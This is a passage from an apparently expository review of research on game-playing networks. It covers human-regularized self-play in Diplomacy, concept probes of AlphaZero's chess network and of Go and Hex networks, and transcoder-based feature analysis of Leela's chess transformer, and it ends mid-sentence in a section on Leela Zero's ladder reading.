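Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The first action keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second has its weight of 0.1 multiplied by $e^{1/\lambda}$:

| $\lambda$ | Weight of the second action | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 | 0.27 / 1.17 = 0.23 |
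| 0.5 | 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 | 0.74 / 1.64 = 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 22,026 = 2,203 | over 0.99 |

If both actions had the same value, the exponential factors would cancel and the program would choose exactly as people do. This suits conventions, where several arrangements are equally good as long as everyone follows the same one. When human habits are clearly bad, the values outweigh them. One drawback of relying on human data is that an action people never choose keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

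In Diplomacy, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, so the program applies the rule to all seven players repeatedly until their policies settle. With $\lambda = 0.1$, Jacob and colleagues' program predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did, and against six imitators it scored 1.4 times as much as an imitator did. They also found a benefit in chess and Go, where ordinary Monte Carlo tree search already balances values against a prior. A search of 50 simulations, guided by networks trained on human games, raised the accuracy of predicting moves from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals and from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900.

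Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used the rule during self-play itself to train a program called Diplodocus. The human policy $\tau$ stays fixed throughout training, so the conventions can't drift far. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$, because some people follow habit more closely than others. It chooses its own orders with a very small $\lambda$, usually 0.0001, so human habits influence its play mainly through its predictions of the other players.

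Four programs were tested in 200 games, each with one program and six people who didn't know which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average, a program trained to exploit the human imitator scored 23%, and DORA scored 13%. By Elo, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the results put Diplodocus at expert level and clearly ahead of DORA, but they don't establish that it was better than the best people. Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each named a Diplodocus version as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

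Some researchers have tried to avoid using human data when training programs to cooperate with people. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that these methods had worked in simplified settings but had not yet matched people in large cooperative games.

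## Which human concepts appear inside a self-taught network, and when?

AlphaZero's chess network learned only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its activations can't have been copied from human play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched for 209 human concepts at every layer of the network and at many points during training. The team, mostly from DeepMind and Google, included former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They repeated part of the analysis on more training runs in the 2022 journal version.

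### Sparse probes and their controls

The team defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, and others are scores. The team took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a version of the chess program that still evaluated positions with a formula written by people. The formula's terms include material, mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), space (how many safe squares a side has in the centre), threats, and king safety, which combines the attackers near the king with the pawns that shelter it. The team programmed the other 116 concepts itself, including forks, pins, control of open files and many features of pawn structure.

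The positions came from 100,000 games chosen at random from ChessBase, a database of human games. The team trained each probe on up to 100,000 different positions. For concepts measured by a score, they tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the answers were yes.

AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 layers. If $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the activations of one layer, the probe for a score is the weighted sum

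$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$$

and the probe for a yes-or-no concept passes this sum through the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's true value in position $n$. With so many activations, a probe could fit accidents of the training positions. The second term makes every non-zero weight costly, so most weights end up at zero and the probe relies on a small share of the activations. Such a probe is called sparse. The team set $\lambda$ for each probe by trying several values on separate positions.

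For scores, the measure of success on the test positions was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \left(c_n - g(\mathbf{z}_n)\right)^2}{\sum_n \left(c_n - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as it would be from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts the team used twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy counts as 0.8 and coin-flipping as 0.

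Three controls help interpret these scores. Probes on the raw input measure what a sparse weighted sum can extract without any computation by the network. Probes on the network at step 0, when its weights are random, measure how much of the score comes merely from spreading the board over thousands of activations. Probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero everywhere, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.

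The board already determines the value of every concept, so a score above these baselines means only that the network has made the information easier to extract.

### What the probes found in which layers

For each concept, the team plotted the probe's score against both the training step and the layer, and called the result a what-when-where plot. In the trained network, these plots show several different patterns:

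| Concept | Probe's score from the first layer to the last |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rises above 0.75 by layer 10, then levels off |
| The player is in check | Rises over the early layers |
| The player can capture the queen | Rises over the early layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one move | Rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores | Peaks early, then drops |
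| Number of pawns on the colour of one's own bishop | Low everywhere |

Stockfish's total score combines all of its terms, yet a sparse weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations predicted it with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. Predictions of many other concepts also stopped improving by about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either choose moves or compute things that their list of concepts does not cover.

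Concepts that involve attacks take several layers to compute because each convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Early layers can detect an attack on the queen by a nearby piece, but only later layers can detect one from across the board.

The mate-threat concept applies when the opponent could checkmate immediately if the player to move had to pass. Whether it applies depends on the opponent's possible moves, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes at least one move ahead instead of relying on the search for all look-ahead. This is evidence that the information is present in the network. Other researchers have since intervened on Leela's network to find out whether look-ahead influences its moves.

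Threats, material and imbalance may peak early because later layers use these quantities for further calculations and then discard them, or because later layers encode them in a way that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. Either way, a study that probes only the last layer can miss them. In AlphaZero, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. This fits the view of chess analysts who had studied AlphaZero's games and thought that it evaluated material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8.

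The probes failed to find a disproportionate number of the concepts that involve pawns. This may be due more to the probes than to the network. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a pawn concept tends to need more non-zero weights, which the probes' training discourages.

Material shows how restrictive this can be. Each side's total material and the difference between the two totals are all exact weighted sums of the input planes, but the probes could predict only the totals from the raw input. Computing the difference requires a non-zero weight for nearly every kind of piece on every square. One side's total falls steadily over a game, so a few inputs are presumably enough for a rough estimate. A concept may therefore score low at the input only because it needs too many weights, even if it is easy to extract there.

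### Material first, king safety and mobility later

AlphaZero trained for a million steps in this study. From about step 32,000, only 3% of the way through, many concepts became much easier to predict. The score for predicting Stockfish's total evaluation began to rise after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, the team turned the method around and predicted the value output $v$ from a list of concepts $\mathbf{c}$:

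$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + b\right)$$

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. A concept with a large weight helps to predict AlphaZero's evaluation. The team first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps of training on self-play games, the weights of the other pieces, divided by the weight of a pawn, approached the conventional values that beginners learn.

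The team then predicted the value output from six of Stockfish's terms, scaled to have the same spread. In the 2021 version, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Space came late and had a low weight. In the 2022 version, which averaged over three training runs, material and space had weights distinguishable from zero by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed after step 8,000 and grew substantially only from 32,000. Both versions place material well before king safety and mobility, but they differ on space. The sixth term, imbalance, which gives bonuses for combinations such as a pair of bishops, hardly helped to predict the value output at any stage.

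These weights are correlations too. A positive weight for mobility means AlphaZero tends to rate positions with high mobility higher, but the rating could depend on something else that usually accompanies mobility.

Kramnik's reading of the games supports the same order. Before he had seen any of the other results, the team gave him games between versions of AlphaZero from training steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the one from step 32,000 handled material well. In his view, the main improvement by step 64,000 was king safety. By step 128,000, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, survived the attack and won with the extra material.

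Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before longer-term positional play. To test this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from 32,000 by 365 Elo in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The version from step 128,000 beat the one from 64,000 by 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. It is weak because the quiet openings also produced more draws, which reduce the measured difference between two players whatever its cause.

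Experiments on smaller versions of chess provide an independent check on the order in which networks learn concepts. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained one network by self-play on a 4 × 5 board and another on a 6 × 6 board, and probed them for four concepts. In the 4 × 5 network, material advantage appeared first, then threats to the opponent's queen, and then threats of checkmate. They suggest that material comes first because early games are nearly random. In such games, a player with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to give checkmate by accident, so material is a simple and reliable predictor of the winner.

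The 4 × 5 network never represented being in check more than weakly, yet it learned to draw almost every game against itself. An exhaustive search confirmed that a draw is the correct result. A network can evidently play very well without a clear linear representation of a concept people consider basic. On the 6 × 6 board, probes detected material advantage and mate threats in the network before training. Without testing the untrained network, a researcher would have credited these concepts to learning.

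### Openings change in the same period

For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy output gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Over about the next 30,000, it began to favour moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, the most popular first moves among people. Its replies to the king's pawn move changed just as quickly. Four standard replies together had 20% of the probability at the start, when all 20 possible replies were about equally likely, and 80% by step 60,000.

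McGrath and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because the network first had to learn what pieces are worth. Only then does a good opening lead to an advantage that it can recognise. The timing fits, since material becomes important between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, but they did not test the explanation, for example by checking whether a network trained with correct piece values from the start learned openings sooner. Random games left over from the start of training did not cause the delay, since the initial random positions ran out within 250 steps and a newer network began generating the games every 1,000 steps.

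The team also compared AlphaZero with five centuries of human games. They measured the variety of first moves by the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of first move $a$. Twenty equally likely moves give 4.32 bits, and a single certain move gives 0. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, which is as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Human entropy rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone began with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

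AlphaZero started with every move and discarded most of them, while people started with one and added others. The comparison is uneven because only 135 human games survive from the earliest period, and the human record contains few beginners' games, whereas AlphaZero's training includes the games it played as a beginner. Random noise in self-play also keeps some probability on every move.

The choice between good openings varied from one training run to another. In the opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black's two main replies on the third move are to bring out a knight (the Berlin defence) and to push the pawn on the a-file. Many players today consider them equally good, although for years most thought the Berlin slightly worse. Four runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random numbers gave these probabilities:

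| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly preferred one of the two replies, with half the networks preferring each. Self-play training amplifies small differences between moves, which may explain why a network gives two equally good replies such unequal probabilities.

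McGrath and colleagues repeated all their probes on a second training run and found closely matching what-when-where plots. The order in which concepts emerge therefore seems to depend more on chess and the training method than on chance, whereas chance largely determines which of two equally good openings the network plays.

### What the probe's worst errors have in common

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

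Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's queen in return. White is a queen behind, but the sides will be level after the recapture. Stockfish's formula can ignore the recapture because the search plays out such exchanges before relying on the formula. AlphaZero's search may use the network to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange, so the network has to account for the recapture itself.

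The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations alone. Its errors suggest that these activations reflect the coming capture. The team reports that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step it tried, so it did not pick the example from many. But 12 positions are a small sample, and the explanation based on the two searches remains a hypothesis.

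### Go terms in the comments of human teachers

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its human concepts from the words of Go players rather than from a chess program's formula. The researchers collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers commented on the games of weaker players. Of these, 9,524 were played on the full-sized board, with 458,182 comments. For each position, a probe had to predict from a network's activations whether the comment contained a particular word. The words tested were the 30 most common Go terms and, as a control, 60 ordinary words.

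They probed two networks: one that had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur, and ELF OpenGo, the self-play program that KataGo later beat. To compute the scores below, take one random position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment doesn't. The score is the chance that the probe ranks the first position higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
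|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

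The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so a term that was easy to predict from one was almost always easy to predict from the other. The self-play network did slightly better on most terms, even though it had learned from no human games. Go terms were easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it.

Comments are noisy labels because a teacher may mention an atari that never happened in the game or leave out one that both players can see. Tomlin and colleagues therefore also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. Probes predicted these patterns with average scores of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words in the comments. Both networks encoded the rule-based patterns best in their early layers and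 the words best in later ones, which the team takes as a sign that the comments describe more abstract features of the position.

Some of the probes' success may come from just detecting how full the board is. The three most predictable terms, pincer, joseki and *fuseki* (the opening), all belong mainly to the early part of a game. The ordinary word "opponents" also scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to the word's association with certain Go situations.

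The study covers only finished networks, so it can't show when the concepts appeared. For Go, the evidence on timing comes from AlphaGo Zero's games, which progressed from capturing stones to life-and-death and territory.

### Representing a concept and using it: the case of Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested separately whether a network represents a concept and whether the program can use it. They studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on six-sided cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Stones never move, and draws are impossible. The program was an AlphaZero-style network with tree search, which another researcher had trained on a 9 × 9 board, with versions saved at 21 points during training.

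Hex players have names for many useful arrangements of stones. In a bridge, two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the owner can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The team tested nine such concepts, including a negative one, the dead cell, which can no longer affect the result no matter who fills it.

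The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. On the boards without the concept, they scattered the stones that would have formed it, so that counting stones wouldn't help a probe tell the boards apart. They also trained each probe a second time on boards whose cells they had shuffled in the same way every time. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the arrangements mean nothing in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the normal and the shuffled boards, which they call selectivity, measures how much the network's knowledge of Hex contributes to the probe's accuracy.

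The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept on which the program wins if it responds correctly and loses otherwise. With a bridge, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other.

The network represented most of the concepts, and by the end of training the program passed the behavioural tests for all the positive concepts. Results on these tests improved before the probe results did, and the program with search passed them earlier in training than the policy output alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first, and that the network learns it later by learning to predict the search's moves. AlphaZero's training is designed to work this way, but the value output could have learned a concept first, and the search could then have used it.

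The network represented urgent concepts best in its later layers. The last layers best represented a bridge that was enough to win at once, while the middle layers best represented one that was only a link in an unfinished chain. Lovering and colleagues see a similar pattern in AlphaZero's chess network, where check is clearest in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones. They suggest two possible reasons: urgent concepts bear directly on the next move, which the network computes last, and recognising them may require information from the whole board.

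Dead cells were the exception, as the probes were less successful on them and the program still filled one in about 25% of the tests at the end of training. Filling a dead cell wastes a move, but AlphaZero's training rewards only winning, so it doesn't penalize a wasted move when the game is already decided. A network may therefore learn little about a concept that people can prove correct if ignoring it rarely changes the result.

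The team points out that all the positive concepts appeared on boards where someone was about to complete a chain, so a program could pass the tests by following the general rule of blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain. The team also notes that it did not check whether the program fails to use a concept on the same boards where the probe fails to find it. The study shows that the program can use these concepts and that the network represents them, but not that the program uses the representation the probe found.

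### Objections to concept probing

A probe may detect a feature that is correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on new positions, but the same correlation may hold there. Changing one concept while holding the others fixed is often impossible in chess. For instance, if a queen shields its king from an attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Lovering and colleagues did the most to remove such correlations, by building their own boards. Tomlin and colleagues used control words to rule out that any word would be predictable, but their probes may still predict a Go term from the stage of the game.

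A probe also cannot show that a network's moves depend on a concept. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found information about the opponent's moves by probing a chess network, but activation patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information influenced the chosen move. McGrath and colleagues state that their results are correlations, and Tomlin and colleagues make no causal claim. Neither team intervened on the activations to test its concepts.

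Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured a concept's importance without changing the network's activations. They retrained the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use, each time leaving out all positions that contained a certain concept, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, and then had the resulting programs play to see how much weaker each had become. As a check, they included a concept that should be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares. They conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable sign of a concept's importance. They recommend using more flexible probes and also probing the networks that never saw the concept. If a probe can still find the concept in such a network, then finding it in the normal network is poor evidence that the network learned it because it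 was useful.

There is also no score at which a concept counts as present. An $r^2$ of 0.75 could mean that the network has most of the concept, or that it has a related one. McGrath and colleagues argue that changes in the score are more informative than its level, and that a sharp rise during training, well above the untrained network, suggests that the network is computing something relevant. Selectivity in the Hex study also uses a comparison instead of an absolute score, but neither method provides a threshold.

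The choice of concepts raises a different problem, because Stockfish's threats score combines facts, such as which pieces are under attack, with weights for how much each attack matters. A low probe score could mean that AlphaZero's network doesn't compute the attacks or that it values them differently. The probes found specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, which suggests that it values them differently. Stockfish's weights are also not a reliable standard, since replacing its hand-written formula with a neural network immediately made it 80 Elo stronger, according to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). The Go and Hex studies avoid depending on an engine by taking their concepts from players' vocabulary.

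McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games rather than the positions AlphaZero trained on. A fixed set of positions let them compare different stages of training, but concepts that occur together in human games may not occur together elsewhere. Hammersborg and Strümke instead took positions from games between many versions of their own networks, with added randomness, and still found the concepts of material and threats.

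Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested a transformer that had not learned by self-play on unfamiliar positions. They trained probes on ordinary chess positions and applied them to 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. For the best of their three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, for example from 84% to 72% for knights on strong outposts. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the probes had also seen only ordinary positions, so some of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network. Accuracy on ordinary chess was highest in the early layers and much lower near the end, as with several of AlphaZero's concepts.

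## What smaller features does the network compute?

The probes that found material and king safety in AlphaZero could only find concepts that someone had already defined. Researchers can instead split the network's computation into many small features and then try to name them. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for every layer of BT4, one of Leela's large transformers.

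### Why single neurons are hard to read

After its attention step, each layer of BT4 has a feed-forward step, in which a small network processes each square separately. The units of this network are called neurons, and each computes one number per square. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to understand than a neuron whose number was high only when, say, a knight was under attack.

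The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more useful features to store than neurons, but only a few features apply to any one square, so it can store each feature as a pattern across many neurons and reuse those neurons for other features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions from a long list, using as few directions as possible each time.

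An early attempt to apply this to chess had mixed results. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studied Leela's older convolutional networks. Each input combined the activations for one position with those for a position a few moves later, reached through either strong or weaker play. Training encouraged some features to capture what the strong and weaker continuations shared and others to capture how they differed. Poupart hand-picked the features to show, such as one that seemed to mark threats by a rook. A simple classifier used the features meant to capture differences to pick out strong continuations, but only 57.5% of its picks were right. Some features were unhelpful, including one that responded mainly to the corner square a1.

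### Replacing a layer with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder instead takes the input of a feed-forward step and predicts its output, so it imitates what the step does. For a square with input $\mathbf{x}$, Lin and colleagues' transcoder computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K\left(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

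The first equation gives a score to each of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 highest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the contributions of those 30. Each row of $W_E$ determines what a feature responds to, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the feature adds to the output. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ close to the step's real output, while Leela's own weights stay fixed.

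For the attention steps, the team used low-rank sparse attention, a method from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). It replaces the layer's 32 attention heads with 16,384 much simpler ones, of which 30 are active on any square. Each carries a single number between squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from square $i$ to square $j$, and $\mathbf{w}$ maps each square's activations to one number. The sum has one term per square, so a researcher can see, for instance, that an activation on h7 came from a bishop on d3.

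The replacements are only approximate. Their explained variance, the same measure as the $r^2$ of the AlphaZero probes, was above 0.6 in every layer. It was lowest for attention in the middle layers, where the features may miss up to 40% of the variation in the output. The average error was less than 30% of the output's size. Lin and colleagues measured each replacement separately and do not report how well the network plays with all thirty in place, so it is unclear how much the errors would add up. Their experiments on individual features avoid this problem because they change the activations of the original network. But the features can't include a pattern that exists only in the part of the output that the replacements miss.

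### What the features respond to

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They often then check the label by intervening on the feature, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes for language models. Lin and colleagues had three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, score how consistent each feature's active squares were on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The players also rated both kinds of sparse feature as more complex than the neurons, so simplicity does not explain their higher consistency. The team hid which squares the attention features drew on to keep the comparison blind, and this may have lowered those features' score.

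The team also wrote rules for 21 features and tested them automatically. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. Four examples, with layers counted from 1:

| The feature marks a square where | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| an opposing knight stands | 1 | 100% | 100% |
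| the player's pawn can capture a piece | 7 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| an opposing rook defends along its row | 1 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| the opposing queen threatens checkmate | 2 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Recall is often low because the rule is broader than the feature. A transcoder may split one human concept among several features, each covering some of the cases. One feature marks the starting square of the network's preferred move with 88.0% precision but 1.7% recall, so other features presumably mark that square in most positions. The lower precision comes partly from the test, which counts a feature as active once it exceeds 10% of its maximum. But when precision is 67%, the label may also be partly wrong.

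The team chose these 21 features from about 490,000 because it could interpret them. Monroe and colleagues offer a fairer sample from Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder on two of its eight layers and described the first 20 features in each, whose order is arbitrary. Of the 38 features whose descriptions they print, they mark six as not interpretable and one as only partly so. The others include a square from which the player's knight could give check and an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. A few labels join two unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn. The sample probably overstates how readable the whole network is, because they picked these layers partly for their readable features. They also did not test precision or recall.

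*Sparse Transformer* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has an independent list of a network's true features, so it's impossible to verify whether the features a transcoder finds are genuine or artefacts of the fitting. Interventions can at least show that changing a feature changes the network's moves as its label predicts.

### A checkmate that the network ranks second

BT4's policy output finds the right move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. Lin and colleagues examined a position where it fails. White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 (Qxh7). A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, so the king can't take it, and a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from taking it. The network gives Qxh7 a probability of 28.8%. It gives a higher probability, 35.8%, to capturing the knight with a pawn (fxg7), and 26.1% to a queen capture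 on d7 (Qxd7).

To find the features behind each move, the team changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of the original network:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, a\, \mathbf{w}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation, $\mathbf{w}$ is its output direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. With $\alpha = -1$, the feature's contribution disappears. They removed each active feature in turn and kept the 200 that most affected the move's probability. They then removed earlier features to see which later ones changed, and linked the features into a graph that they call a reasoning pathway.

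The pathway for Qxh7 suggested several more specific tests:

| Intervention | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block what three attention features carry from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Steer against the same three features with $\alpha = -2$ | 0.7% |
| Copy the rook-defence feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

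The three attention features, in layers 2, 8 and 9, represent the bishop's control of h7. Blocking them lowers the move's probability by only about five percentage points. The team attributes this small drop to the network spreading the same information over features in several layers, and the three features do add nearly the same direction to the activations. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ lowers the probability to 0.7%, but it subtracts twice each feature's contribution instead of just removing it. The steering result therefore shows that this direction can control the move, while the five-point drop is a better estimate of what the three features normally contribute.

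The rook test is more convincing because the feature's label predicts the result. The feature is active on g7, which the rook defends, but not on h7. Copying it to h7 should affect the network as if the rook defended that square too, so Qxh7 would lose the queen. After the copy, the probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.3%, and a later feature for diagonally supported queen checks next to the king dropped to zero. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 would be a useful control.

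The effect of the g2 pawn is harder to explain, since the pawn plays no part in the checkmate, though it does protect the queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and that feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. The team concludes that the network gives too much weight to its defences and so underrates the immediate win. But steering against the queen-exchange feature with $\alpha = -2$ raised Qxh7 by only 3.6 points, compared with 62 points for removing the pawn feature, so most of the effect must come through something else. Without the pawn feature, the raw score of Qxh7 rose by 1.5, while those of fxg7 and Qxd7 fell by 3.1 and 4.2. The pawn feature therefore seems mainly to support the alternatives to Qxh7.

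The team describes four more cases, including a knight defending against a threatened checkmate and a sacrifice that a player rated above 2100 might miss. They did not choose these positions at random, and they focused on moves with a probability above 25%, whose pathways are clearer. The cases show that pathways can make sense in chess terms, but not how often they do.

### Candidate moves are computed largely in parallel

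Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the network's two most probable moves over many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features that the two moves shared by the number of different features in the two sets combined:

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% |
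| Top two moves within 20 points of each other | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Features chosen at random, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7% means that about 13 of the 100 features are the same. The two sets also had little influence on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%. The network therefore seems to work on candidate moves side by side rather than one at a time.

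Leela's policy head encourages this arrangement because it computes a move's score from the activations on the move's starting and destination squares. By the last layer, nearly all the influence on a move comes from features on those two squares. This may partly explain the low overlap. If the team counted a feature separately on each square, as their notation suggests, two moves could use the same kinds of features on different squares and still have no overlap. That would also fit the higher overlap between moves that start from the same square.

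### How attention follows the pieces' moves

Monroe and colleagues looked at attention directly. Their architecture, Chessformer, which both Maia-3 and recent Leela networks use, adds a content term (the query–key product) and a geometry term, $b_{ij}$, to get each attention score. The geometry term comes from a compressed description of the whole board:

$$b_{ij} = \sum_k c_k\, T^{(k)}_{ij}$$

Each template $T^{(k)}$ is a learned 64 × 64 table with one number for every pair of squares. All layers share the templates, and each attention head mixes them with its own coefficients $c_k$, which depend on the position. Maia-3 has 128 templates.

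To see what each term contributes, the team recorded attention in Maia-3 on 30,000 positions. They took the 64 scores with which one square attends to the others and measured how strongly they correlate with the scores in a different position, or with those of a different square in the same position:

| Average correlation | Same square, different positions | Different squares, same position |
|---|---|---|
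| Geometry term | 0.770 | 0.005 |
| Content term | 0.230 | 0.816 |

The geometry term depends mostly on which square is attending and changes little between positions. The content term changes between positions, but within a position it gives high scores to the same squares for nearly every attending square. These high-scoring squares often hold important pieces. The sum of the two terms therefore favours important pieces within the attending piece's reach.

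The geometry term still adapts, mainly to the stage of the game. In one head in the last layer of a Leela network, it covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves in the endgame, when few pieces remain and the king becomes active. The team described these attention patterns but did not alter individual ones to see how the network's moves changed.

Some attention heads have a role that is easy to name. Litman used ablation to study a head that suppresses aimless knight moves in the 5-million-weight Maia-3. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* reports that the score for a knight fork in Maia-3 rises sharply after the attention step of block 5.

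### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The clearest example from Go is the ladder, which usually fails if a stone of the defender's colour lies in its path. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how Leela Zero's 40-block convolutional network computes whether a ladder will work. Unlike AlphaGo and KataGo, Leela Zero receives no ladder information as input, only the stones and whose turn it is.

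Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a stone blocked the ladder. The policy output gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked. Du then copied activations from the blocked board into the computation for the clear one and measured

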